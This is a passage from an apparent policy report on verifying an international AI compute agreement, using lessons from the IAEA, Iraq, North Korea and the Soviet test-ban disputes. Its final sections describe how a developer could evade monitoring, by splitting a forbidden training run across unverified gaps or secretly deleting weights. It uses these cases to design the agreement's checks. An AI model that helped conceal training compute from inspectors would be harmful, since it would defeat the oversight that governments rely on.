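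Iran's argument about the threat of attack is better. In its statement to the November meeting, it pointed out that the United States, as a member of the Board, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. The United States was also offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Coe and Vaynman see this exposure as the main obstacle to arms control. An innocent government in Iran's position might well hide its uranium, so the refusal is only weak evidence that Iran is making a bomb.

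The Western reply does not really answer this. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four powers note that the agency sees "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors out. That covers radiation and unstable buildings, but not the risk of another air raid. The four powers also maintain that no circumstances can suspend safeguards, but this position is less persuasive because one of them bombed the sites.

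Still, a threat of attack does not excuse every refusal. Even under the model agreement's exception for unusual circumstances, a state must offer inspectors another way to do their job. Iran could have reported which material it considered lost in the buildings destroyed by the attacks, since this would have told its attackers little. It could then have negotiated separately over the location of the surviving uranium. The IAEA also suggested "technical and gradual measures" in November 2026. Iran bears more of the responsibility each time it refuses a step that would not help an attacker.

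An AI compute agreement could distinguish in advance between losing monitoring and refusing to restore it. The monitored government would not be held responsible for monitoring lost in an attack, but it would still have to provide whatever evidence it safely could. The deadline for the rest would start only when the threat had ended. Someone would have to decide when that was, and the attacker should have no vote. Inspectors from countries outside the conflict could hold any information that might help to select targets. Ukraine lost monitoring in a war but did not refuse to restore it, so it would have had little trouble under these terms.

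The delay itself would do more harm in the case of AI. If Iran opens its tunnels in 2027, inspectors can still compare the uranium with the 440.9 kg in their records. But if a missile strike destroyed most of the hypothetical data centre and the government moved 20,000 surviving chips to a secret site, those chips could exceed the cap in about 15 days. Finding them a year later would not settle whether they had.

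## Monitoring lost without fault: Ukraine, Japan and routine failures

Inspectors regularly lose seals and camera footage without accusing anyone of a violation. They treat the loss as a gap to repair, and they can usually repair it because the nuclear material is still there to measure. Ukraine's losses in 2022 were far more serious but ended in much the same way. In Japan, inspectors and a plant operator needed years to settle how much plutonium was stuck in the equipment, and North Korea accused the IAEA of favouring Japan.

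### How inspectors repair a gap

The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. An inspector has to cut it off and take it to Vienna for checking. If the wire has snapped, the inspector cannot tell when it broke, so the gap in monitoring may go back to the previous visit. An electronic seal sends light through a fibre-optic loop and records the time whenever the loop opens or closes, which can shorten the gap to minutes.

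Without that record, the gap can be long. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of two to three per site. Large plants get many more visits, so a small site may go most of a year without one.

Cameras can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a loose cable or a burnt-out lamp. The inspector then looks for another device that covered the same area. Where material is hard to measure again, such as used fuel in a closed storage cask, the IAEA often installs two monitoring systems that work on different principles, so that one fault is unlikely to disable both. Past computation is even harder to measure again, so inspectors at a data centre would have a strong reason to install two systems as well.

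If nothing else covered the gap, the inspector has what the IAEA calls a discrepancy, a mismatch within the records or between the records and what inspectors observe. A discrepancy of one significant quantity or more is a possible anomaly, and signs of tampering with a seal are an anomaly regardless of the quantity. Inspectors ask the operator for an explanation and re-verify the material by counting the items, weighing some of them and measuring their radiation. If the results match the earlier ones, the inquiry normally ends.

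When doubts remain, the IAEA can withhold its approval without alleging a breach. According to its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), it must address every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency before it concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) recorded that the agency could no longer draw this conclusion about one country it had previously cleared, though it had found no sign that the country had diverted declared material.

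The agency has since taken a stricter line with some countries that have little or no nuclear material. Their agreements use a 1974 text that suspends most inspection procedures. The Board approved a stricter text in 2005, and the IAEA (2025) now draws no safeguards conclusion about countries that have kept the old one. The agency openly admits that it cannot verify these countries' compliance, but it does not accuse them of violations. An AI compute agreement could have a similar status for a data centre with an unexplained gap, as a step between clearing the government and finding it in breach.

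A harsher response to every fault could make monitoring worse. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) warn in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the alarms or even switch off the detection systems.

### Ukraine under occupation

Russian forces seized the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion. The next day Ukraine told the IAEA that it had "lost control over nuclear material" there, in a special report of the kind that paragraph 68 of the model agreement requires. It sent another on 4 March about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and a third in July about three smaller locations in the south-east, according to the IAEA (2025).

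Ukraine still had a duty to admit inspectors to sites its officials no longer controlled. The Board blamed Russia, expressing "grave concern" on 3 March that Russian aggression was impeding inspections, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022). An AI compute agreement could avoid this mismatch by requiring whichever party controls a building to admit inspectors.

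Chernobyl's monitoring systems stopped sending data to the IAEA in Vienna on 27 February. Days later the agency also lost the data from Zaporizhzhia, as Ukrinform's *IAEA loses control over systems that monitor nuclear material* reported. Russian troops left Chernobyl at the end of March, and in late April inspectors verified the nuclear material there, which the IAEA (2022) considered enough to re-establish continuity of knowledge. Technicians then set up satellite links. By early May the agency had recovered the data from all its unattended monitors at the site, according to TASS's *IAEA says remote transfer of Chernobyl NPP monitoring data restored* (2022). The inspectors' verification came about two months after the data stopped, within the agency's standard three-month goal for detecting a diversion of used fuel.

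The IAEA reported that the restored connection to Zaporizhzhia failed twice more that summer, from 30 May to 12 June and from 25 June to 1 July. During the first of these failures, servers at the plant stored the data and sent all of it once the link worked again, according to the Ukrainian operator's account in Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022). The agency had lost its live view of the plant but not the record. Because Russian soldiers controlled the site, the reliability of the stored data depended on how well the equipment was protected against tampering.

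Grossi stressed that inspectors must carry out some checks in person, so stored data was not enough. In the IAEA's *Update 75* (2022), he called the situation at Zaporizhzhia "unsustainable". Inspectors had not been there since before the invasion, and the first IAEA mission did not arrive until September.

By August 2025 the agency had staff at all five of Ukraine's main nuclear sites. They had checked the inventories at some facilities, and all the remote data from the previous three months had reached Vienna. The occupiers still kept staff out of parts of Zaporizhzhia, including the western end of the turbine halls and, since July 2024, the central warehouse. In its September report the IAEA wrote that it had not found "any indication that would give rise to a proliferation concern". This does not mean that inspectors had checked everything, but it is close to what the agency reports about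 most countries at peace.

### Plutonium stuck in the equipment at Tokai

Japan had two large plutonium discrepancies at Tokai, a nuclear complex north of Tokyo. The first was at a plant that opened in October 1988 and made reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium. Technicians handled the powder in 17 gloveboxes, sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. Some stuck to the equipment and got into cracks and pores.

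The designers had expected about 1.5 kg of plutonium to stick in each box, or roughly 25 kg in all. Soon after the plant opened, operators and inspectors noticed an unusual amount building up. The total reached about 20 kg in 1990 and 70 kg by 1994, with 43 kg in just three of the boxes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*.

Nobody had strong reason to think the plutonium had left the building. The operator and American experts had built an instrument to measure it through the walls of the boxes, but Lyman puts the uncertainty at about 15%, or more than 10 kg of the 70 kg. The agency therefore could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. It asked the operator, a government-funded corporation, to cut open the boxes and measure the plutonium directly. The operator resisted until May 1994, when the Nuclear Control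 Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public.

The corporation then shut the plant and replaced the old gloveboxes for $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for. Officials said this was the best they could do, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The agency aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within one month, but most of this discrepancy remained unresolved until about eight years after the plant opened.

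A burden-shifting rule with a 30-day deadline would have put Japan in noncompliance for most of that time, although nearly all the plutonium was in the boxes. But a deadline might also have made the operator open them sooner. The operator had let inspectors in throughout and refused only the expensive measurement they needed to account for the plutonium.

### The 206 kg shortfall

The second discrepancy was at Tokai's reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it began operating in 1977, as The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported. The expected figure came largely from calculations of how much plutonium a reactor should have produced in its fuel, so if those calculations were too high, some of the missing plutonium had never existed.

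By April the government had explained most of the shortfall, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Mixed with highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Unexplained | 59 kg |

The ministry attributed the discrepancy to a computational error and said that the IAEA had endorsed its findings. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known the figures so precisely, since plutonium in waste and discarded tubes is hard to measure. The unexplained 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, but it is less than 1% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted, about the size of the error the IAEA expects in reprocessing.

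The agency already knew about the shortfall. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency agreed with Japan in 1996 to take samples from the waste tanks, and told the Japanese authorities in 1998 that its measurements differed from the operator's. The operator then improved its methods while the plant was shut. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head in 2003, said he remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. His confidence rested partly on the agency's own samples, but these could show only how much plutonium was in the waste, not where the last 59 kg was.

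Tokai also had 100 to 150 kg of plutonium in scrap from decades of fuel-making, some of it so contaminated that measurements could be wrong by 10% to 50%. In 1998 the agency announced a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough to measure accurately. Lyman could not find a public account of how the programme ended.

### What force majeure excuses

International law excuses some failures to perform an obligation, including those caused by force majeure. The general rule is in Article 23 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. A state can use the excuse if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to do what it had promised. Great difficulty or expense is not enough, and the excuse fails if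 the state caused the situation or had accepted the risk of it.

The seizure of Chernobyl fits this rule well, but Tokai does not, because opening the gloveboxes there was expensive rather than impossible. A power cut at a data centre is harder to classify. It may be beyond the government's control, but it is foreseeable, and a battery could have kept the cameras running. The agreement could settle this by making each party responsible for backup power, so that a party without it could not plead force majeure.

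The excuse applies only while compliance is impossible. In 1990, an arbitral tribunal applied a similar limit in a case between New Zealand and France. French agents had sunk the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, and France later agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years. In December 1987, France flew one of them to Paris for medical treatment without New Zealand's consent. The tribunal rejected force majeure because keeping the agent on the island had not been impossible. It accepted a related excuse, distress, for the medical evacuation, but found France in breach for failing to send him back once the emergency had passed.

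The ruling supports treating the loss of monitoring separately from a refusal to restore it. An AI compute agreement could make the same distinction after an attack like those on Iran. An earthquake at a data centre would excuse the loss of monitoring but not a refusal to restore it.

Force majeure would probably give little protection under a deemed-violation rule. The parties would arguably have accepted the risk of accidents when they agreed that any loss of monitoring counts as a forbidden run, whatever its cause. Negotiators who wanted such a rule but did not want to punish states for earthquakes would have to write an exception into the text.

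A valid excuse for lost monitoring only determines who is responsible. It gives inspectors no new information about what happened, so they still need some way to find out.

### Patience, trust and a rival's view

The agency could be patient with Ukraine and Japan largely because most of the material was still there. Prompt reporting and access also helped. Ukraine reported its loss of control over Chernobyl within a day, and inspectors re-measured the material as soon as they could safely return. Japan's record was weaker because it discussed the glovebox problem with the agency for years without telling the public, and it delayed the decisive measurement. That measurement was still useful when it came, because plutonium stuck in a glovebox in 1990 was still there in 1996.

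The hypothetical data centre has no equivalent of that plutonium. The closest thing would be a stored record, like the data on the Zaporizhzhia servers. If each monitor kept its own tamper-resistant record, a failed connection would only delay the inspector's answer. If the monitor itself failed, there might be nothing to recover, even if the government reported the fault promptly and let inspectors in freely.

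Trust probably mattered as well. The Arms Control Association described Japan's conduct as "model behavior", and the Carnegie Endowment called its compliance with safeguards exemplary. Some of this trust rested on evidence, since the Arms Control Association estimated that Japan received 20% to 30% of the agency's inspection effort. Brazil also benefited from patience. In 2004 it hid large parts of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect commercial secrets, and Kuperman and colleagues report that it agreed on access with the agency later that year. The Board made no finding against either country.

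North Korea accused the IAEA of "double standards" over Japan on 3 June 1994, a day after the agency reported that it had lost its chance to select fuel rods at Yongbyon. The statement, in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), called the plutonium at Tokai undeclared and demanded a Board discussion and inspections at every Japanese nuclear facility.

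The accusation was self-serving. The agency had known about the build-up for years, and Japan had left the plutonium where inspectors could measure it, while North Korea was keeping them out of two sites and destroying evidence at a third. But North Korea was right that the agency could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium, as the Nuclear Control Institute had also said. Jinzaburo Takagi, a Japanese physicist and critic of the nuclear industry, thought diversion unlikely but warned that other countries might suspect it. He asked in WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) why Japan could "get away with this" when North Korea was under attack over a smaller amount.

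A suspicious government could also point to Yukiya Amano, who as a Japanese Foreign Ministry official in 1994 rejected any comparison with North Korea and said that Japan had hidden nothing from the agency. The Japan Times' *Japan's plutonium stocks safe* (2014) quotes him, by then the agency's Director General, announcing its conclusion that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Nothing suggests that he influenced the conclusion improperly, but a rival could distrust it without proof that he had.

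The United States and China would start an AI compute agreement without the kind of track record that helped Japan. If Chinese inspectors found a 24-hour gap in monitoring at an American data centre, China would put little trust in American assurances, and American inspectors would be just as sceptical of a gap in China. The agreement would therefore have to specify in advance what a country must do to be given time to explain a gap, such as reporting the fault within hours and handing over the monitor's stored data, and apply the same terms to both countries.

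## Accusations that proved wrong or could not be proved

Japan could eventually open the gloveboxes at Tokai and measure the plutonium inside, but Iraq had little to show UN inspectors in 2003. It had secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons twelve years earlier without keeping adequate records. The United States and its allies concluded that the weapons still existed, and invaded. American accusations against North Korea, China and the Soviet Union also proved wrong or could not be proved, but for different reasons.

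### How Iraq disarmed without witnesses

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction in a way inspectors could verify. Sanctions would stay until it did. Iraq decided to hide part of its arsenal, expecting the inspections to end soon. In late June, an IAEA team tried to enter two sites. Iraqis fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads, but the team photographed undeclared uranium enrichment equipment.

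Iraq's leaders now feared another war. According to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, the leaders ordered a scientist, Mahmud Bilal, to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. Bilal said this was impossible, so they had the air force and the missile force help him, and his teams did most of the work in July. In the rush everyone forgot about 10 tons of an ingredient for mustard gas, which they destroyed a month later.

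Iraq had largely disarmed, but it had broken the rules by destroying its weapons without inspectors present. It told the UN about some of the destruction in March 1992, but did not mention the biological weapons, because it did not admit to having had a biological weapons programme until 1995.

Iraq continued to obstruct inspectors for years. It refused long-term monitoring until November 1993, according to the Iraq Survey Group. In 1998 Iraqi officials took a document from an inspector who had found it in an air force safe. It listed the chemical bombs Iraq had dropped in its war with Iran. Iraq stopped cooperating that year, and the UN carried out no weapons inspections from December 1998 to November 2002.

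Officials told some of the lies to protect themselves from their own government. The Washington Times (2005) reported that members of the biological programme had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and were afraid to tell the regime. Even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, officials acted as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer.

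The sanctions also gave Iraq little reason to be honest. Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that new admissions made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept them in place. A party to an AI compute agreement would have the same problem if admitting an old violation brought the same penalty as being caught in a new one.

### A final opportunity to comply

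The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* gave Iraq 30 days to make a complete declaration of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with any failure to cooperate fully, would be "a further material breach". The Council had already declared Iraq in material breach, partly for its failure to cooperate with inspectors.

The Security Council's resolution on Iraq resembled a procedural-breach rule combined with a burden-shifting rule. The Council could have found Iraq in breach without deciding whether any weapons remained. The resolution did not assume that weapons Iraq could not account for still existed. Inspectors would report any failure to comply to the Council, which would then meet to consider the situation.

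Iraq delivered some 12,000 pages of documents on 7 December 2002. Hans Blix, head of the UN's new inspection commission for Iraq, told the Security Council that most of it was a reprint of earlier documents. Iraq had resubmitted one old document without its table of bacterial growth media imports and had renumbered the pages. Blix thought the omission looked deliberate. Inspectors also found about 3,000 pages in a scientist's home after Iraq had said it had no more papers, according to UN News (*Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003).

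Iraq cooperated much better on access. By mid-February the inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice, and they almost always got in promptly. Their laboratory results by then were consistent with Iraq's declarations. The inspectors also found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile violated the Council's limits, since it could fly farther than the 150 km allowed. Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision in March.

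The inspectors could not account for Iraq's old weapons. Whatever Iraq had made and had neither used nor destroyed should still have existed, but the figures for production, use and destruction were all uncertain. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in the war with Iran, while the air force document gave 13,000. Blix reported that the other 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, were unaccounted for. Iraq might still have had them, or one of the two figures might have been wrong.

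Iraqi officials asked the inspectors to presume them innocent. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) refused to presume either innocence or guilt. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) told the Council that it "must not jump to the conclusion" that the 1,000 tonnes existed, but could not exclude the possibility either. He insisted that it was Iraq's job to find the evidence.

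By then Iraq was trying harder. It named 83 people who had helped destroy the chemical weapons, and it dug up eight complete bombs at a disposal site. But Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, pointed out that counting the destroyed bombs would not show how many Iraq had made. Of the 38 people the inspectors had asked to interview in private, only ten had accepted their terms. He judged that Iraq's recent efforts could not count as the "immediate" cooperation the Council had demanded, and that resolving the main questions would take months.

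Some Council members wanted to give the inspectors more time, while others thought Iraq had not decided to comply, according to the United Nations (2003). Inspections ended on 17 March 2003, and the war began two days later.

### What the searchers found

The table sets the inspectors' main open questions beside the Iraq Survey Group's findings.

| Issue | What UN inspectors reported | What the Iraq Survey Group concluded |
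|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 6,500 bombs unaccounted for | No stockpile, and almost all hidden weapons destroyed in 1991 |
| Anthrax | Strong signs that Iraq had made more than the 8,500 litres it declared, and had kept some | Thousands of litres probably undeclared, but only a very small chance that any survived to 2003 |
| VX, a nerve agent | Signs that Iraq had put it into weapons, which Iraq denied | Iraq dropped three VX bombs on Iran in 1988 |
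| Mustard-gas shells | 550 that Iraq said it had lost | Unresolved, with Iraqi officials contradicting each other |

The inspectors were right that Iraq had lied about anthrax and VX. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* cites a former member of the biological programme who said that growth media Iraq had declared "lost" was used to make undeclared anthrax. But Iraq's lies were about what it had made and done before the end of 1991. They were poor evidence of what it still had in 2003, because Iraq had reasons to lie even if it had no weapons left.

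Governments also misread what they saw. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, had told the Council that trucks in satellite images of a munitions depot were there for chemical decontamination. Blix replied that the two images were taken weeks apart and could easily show routine work. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group investigated 11 depots where analysts had suspected chemical weapons and found other plausible explanations for the activity there. It found no chemical weapons activity at the depot with the strongest suspected link to such weapons.

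The Iraq Survey Group's account also has gaps. The group admits that the account depends heavily on Bilal, and its experts fully examined less than a quarter of one percent of the country's 10,000 or more weapons caches. In 2004 the group recovered dozens of old chemical munitions, though these appeared to date from before the Gulf War. According to RFE/RL, Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told the Senate that he could not rule out surviving stocks but judged that there were none.

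The searchers in Iraq had 18 months, an occupying army and access to captured officials, and they still could not account for everything. No Iraqi government could have done so in the four months it had. A board that requires a party to restore confidence by a deadline therefore needs to say how much doubt can remain when the deadline arrives.

Iraq's obstruction was still harmful. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and that Iran was his main reason. Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Even without believing that the stockpiles existed, the Council had good grounds to demand continued monitoring and could have punished Iraq for its false declarations.

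A government could repeat Iraq's mistake under an AI compute agreement. Suppose it discovers an illegal model in one of its laboratories and, fearing a scandal, secretly deletes the weights and training logs. If an inspector later finds signs of the training run, the government can't prove that the model is gone. Iraq could at least dig up bomb fragments, and the UN recovered the remains of 43 to 45 of the 45 special missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed. Deleted weights leave no such remains, and somebody may have kept a copy.

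Under arrangements that Resolution 1441 made binding, Iraq had to ensure that nobody destroyed forbidden items or records unless inspectors were present and had asked for it. An AI compute agreement that already protected job logs from deletion could protect forbidden models too, although inspectors who watched a model being deleted could not rule out hidden copies.

### An empty tunnel in North Korea

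In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Workers had removed so much soil that some analysts thought the space could hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Nearby dams and a pipeline looked like they could be part of a cooling system. North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*.

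In March 1999 the two governments reached an agreement in which North Korea dropped its demand for cash and the United States promised to help it grow potatoes. Sources disagree about how much food the United States gave in exchange for access. NTI counts 600,000 tons delivered after the visit, worth about the $300 million that North Korea had first demanded. American officials maintained that food aid was humanitarian and unrelated to the visit. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States had pledged 500,000 tons in 1998 in response to UN appeals, so it might well have sent much of the food anyway. The potato project also included 100,000 tons of food for labourers and had mixed results, according to *Foreign Assistance* (2000), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress.

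Fourteen Americans went to North Korea in May 1999 and spent three days at the site. They found "an extensive, empty tunnel complex". A second team visited a year later and found it unchanged and still unfinished, according to the State Department (2000). NTI reports that the inspectors concluded the site was not nuclear-related. The Acronym Institute reported that North Korea's news agency said the visit had put the United States in an "embarrassing position".

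The visits could not rule out the original suspicion. North Korea had at least five months between the first talks about the site and the inspection, and the Nautilus Institute's *The Kumchang-ni Inspection and Perry's Visit to North Korea* considered the possibility that it had cleared the site in that time. An empty tunnel also cannot show what its builders had planned to put there. But the Americans found no sign on the second visit that North Korea had resumed work, and the simplest reading is that they had been wrong about the site.

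A State Department spokesman defended the visits, saying that knowing Americans would return might deter North Korea from misusing the site. That is a fair argument, but the arrangement also showed North Korea that it could gain from being suspected. An AI compute agreement that gave inspectors the right to visit suspected data centres would avoid the need to negotiate compensation for each visit.

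### The cargo of the Yinhe

In the summer of 1993 the United States said that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride is used to make nerve gas. China denied it. American planes and warships followed the ship around the Persian Gulf while diplomats looked for a port where someone could search it.

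The evidence seemed strong. In ADST's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018), an American diplomat recalls that customs officials in Singapore had supplied a cargo list that included the container. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) described a plan that the two governments worked out with Saudi Arabia in late August. The ship would dock at Dammam, and Saudi officials would direct the search. Chinese inspectors took part and American observers watched.

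Inspectors searched all 600 containers and found neither of the suspected chemicals. *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the State Department admitted in writing in early September that the search had found no evidence. China demanded an apology for American "bullying", but the United States would only call the affair "unfortunate" (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

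Chinese officials and state media have since cited the Yinhe as an example of an American accusation based on false evidence. Many Chinese accounts also say that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and that this was one reason China built its own system, BeiDou. A new American accusation under an AI compute agreement would remind China of the Yinhe, whatever the evidence.

The original suspicion was not absurd, though. Within a year, inspectors found banned chemicals on another ship with cargo from China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*. The Yinhe dispute was easier to settle because the cargo was still on board. A third country led a search with both sides present, and neither could easily challenge the result. A search would not have worked if the ship had already unloaded.

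### Soviet tests that looked too large

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, but both it and the Soviet Union said they would respect the limit. American seismologists estimated the size, or yield, of Soviet tests from P waves, the fast pressure waves that an explosion sends through the Earth. They knew the yields of many American tests in Nevada, so they could work out how large a signal each yield produced there.

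In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet nuclear tests were a likely violation. An explosion of a given size produces a larger seismic signal at the Soviet test sites than in Nevada, because the crust and upper mantle differ and the rock under Nevada absorbs more of the energy. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argues that failing to correct properly for this difference led to inflated yield estimates and incorrect charges of Soviet cheating.

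A small error in the signal makes a large difference to the yield, because seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and that a Soviet test registers 0.3 higher than an identical test in Nevada. An analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate the yield by

10^(0.3 / 0.75) ≈ 2.5

A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 375 kilotons. Adding seismometers would not help, because they would all show the same bias, and averaging their readings would make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate.

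Both sides of the American debate knew about the problem. Even the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, which argued against the treaty, discussed "path bias", the distortion of waves as they travel through the ground. The two sides disagreed about how large a correction to make. One way to find out was to use surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers and are less sensitive to the rock deep below. Surface-wave estimates put the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 close to 150 kilotons.

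The treaty also provided for a data exchange that would have helped with the correction, but only after ratification. Critics opposed ratification because they said the treaty was unverifiable, and their opposition kept the United States from getting the data. In a study of the negotiations from 1982 to 1990, van der Vink and Paine accuse test-ban opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties so that testing could continue.

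In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. American scientists calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb, so they didn't need to know about the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismometer. The success of the experiments led to ratification in December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). The experiments probably confirmed a change of mind more than they caused it, since Evernden and Marsh had published their criticism in 1987. But a measurement that both governments had watched was harder to dismiss than an argument among seismologists.

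### Which errors a deemed-violation rule would make worse

The accusations against Iraq went wrong because of missing records and bad intelligence, including about the supposed decontamination trucks. Bad intelligence also caused the errors about the Yinhe and Kumchang-ri, and biased measurement caused those about Soviet tests. A deemed-violation rule would affect each kind of error differently.

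Counting unverifiable compute as a violation would do the most harm where records are missing. In Iraq's case, the same rule would have treated 6,500 missing bombs as if they still existed, which is the inference Blix warned against. Iraq could not have escaped the finding by cooperating, because it had no bombs to surrender and no adequate proof that it had destroyed them. It would have been fairer to punish Iraq for destroying weapons in secret and making false declarations, since it had done both.

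Bad intelligence alone does not trigger a deemed-violation rule. The Yinhe's owners let inspectors search the ship, so verification remained possible. The rule becomes dangerous when a government can use a tip to demand access and then count a refusal as a violation. North Korea refused to open the Kumchang-ri site without payment, and the rule would have treated the site as a secret nuclear plant even though it was an empty tunnel. Rivals could also exploit the rule by demanding access to sites they knew the other side needed to keep secret.

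The rule would not have changed the original error about Soviet tests, because American analysts thought they had measured a violation. It would matter once they admitted how uncertain their estimates were. If an estimate could be off by a factor of two, they could not rule out a breach of the 150-kiloton limit for any test they estimated at more than 75 kilotons. A board that treated this uncertainty as a violation would condemn many legal tests. Outside estimates of training compute could cause the same problem.

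These cases cannot show how often such accusations are wrong, because this section includes only those that proved wrong or could not be proved. Blix reminded the Council that tips from governments had also helped inspectors uncover Iraq's real nuclear programme in 1991. To estimate an error rate, a researcher would need a full list of accusations, including those that proved right, and the truth about the unresolved ones. Governments make many accusations in private, so such a list is unlikely to exist.

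## How checks on AI training and deployment fail

Inspectors under an AI compute agreement would face lost records, which misled governments about Iraq, and biased measurements, which misled them about Soviet nuclear tests. Engineers have proposed several ways to check what AI chips are doing and tested some of them, mostly on small models. In those tests, honest operators failed the simpler checks surprisingly often.

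*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the inspector's job into confirming that declared computing is what the country says it is and confirming that there is no undeclared computing. It describes six largely independent ways to check, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff, but warns that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

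### How long a gap has to be

The time a site needs for a forbidden training run is

time = threshold / (chips × speed × utilisation)

The table uses the earlier figures of 10¹⁵ operations a second for speed and 40% for utilisation, the share of that speed a chip reaches in practice.

| Size of site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months |
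| 20,000 chips | 35 hours | 14.5 days | 145 days |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

In one unaccounted-for day, the hypothetical 100,000-chip data centre could complete three training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP but less than 4% of a run of 10²⁶. The IAEA's one-month goal for detecting diverted separated plutonium would be just about fast enough to catch the larger run before it finished. Each run would take half as long if the chips used a less precise number format that doubled their speed, so an agreement needs to specify how it counts operations.

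A developer can spread a prohibited training run over several unverified periods, saving the half-finished run and resuming it weeks later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests adding up the unverified chip-hours. The data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

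At the speed assumed here, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours, and the hypothetical data centre has 2.4 million available every day. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a similar log for AI companies and argues that careful auditing could keep its error to about 6%. Over a year, 6% of this site's time is 53 million chip-hours, enough for seven runs of 10²⁵ FLOP but not for one of 10²⁶. A good log could therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but ruling out the smaller runs would also require other evidence.

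### Counting chips

For an inventory, a country first declares how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records and install cameras at the exits. At the next visit, the count should match after allowing for declared deliveries and disposals. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips whose rough location could be confirmed remotely by timing their replies to servers in known places.

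The inventory fails when the inspector cannot find a listed chip or finds an unlisted one. Either can happen innocently. A broken chip may have gone back to the manufacturer without the right form, or a company may have sold old servers to a dealer that later went bankrupt.

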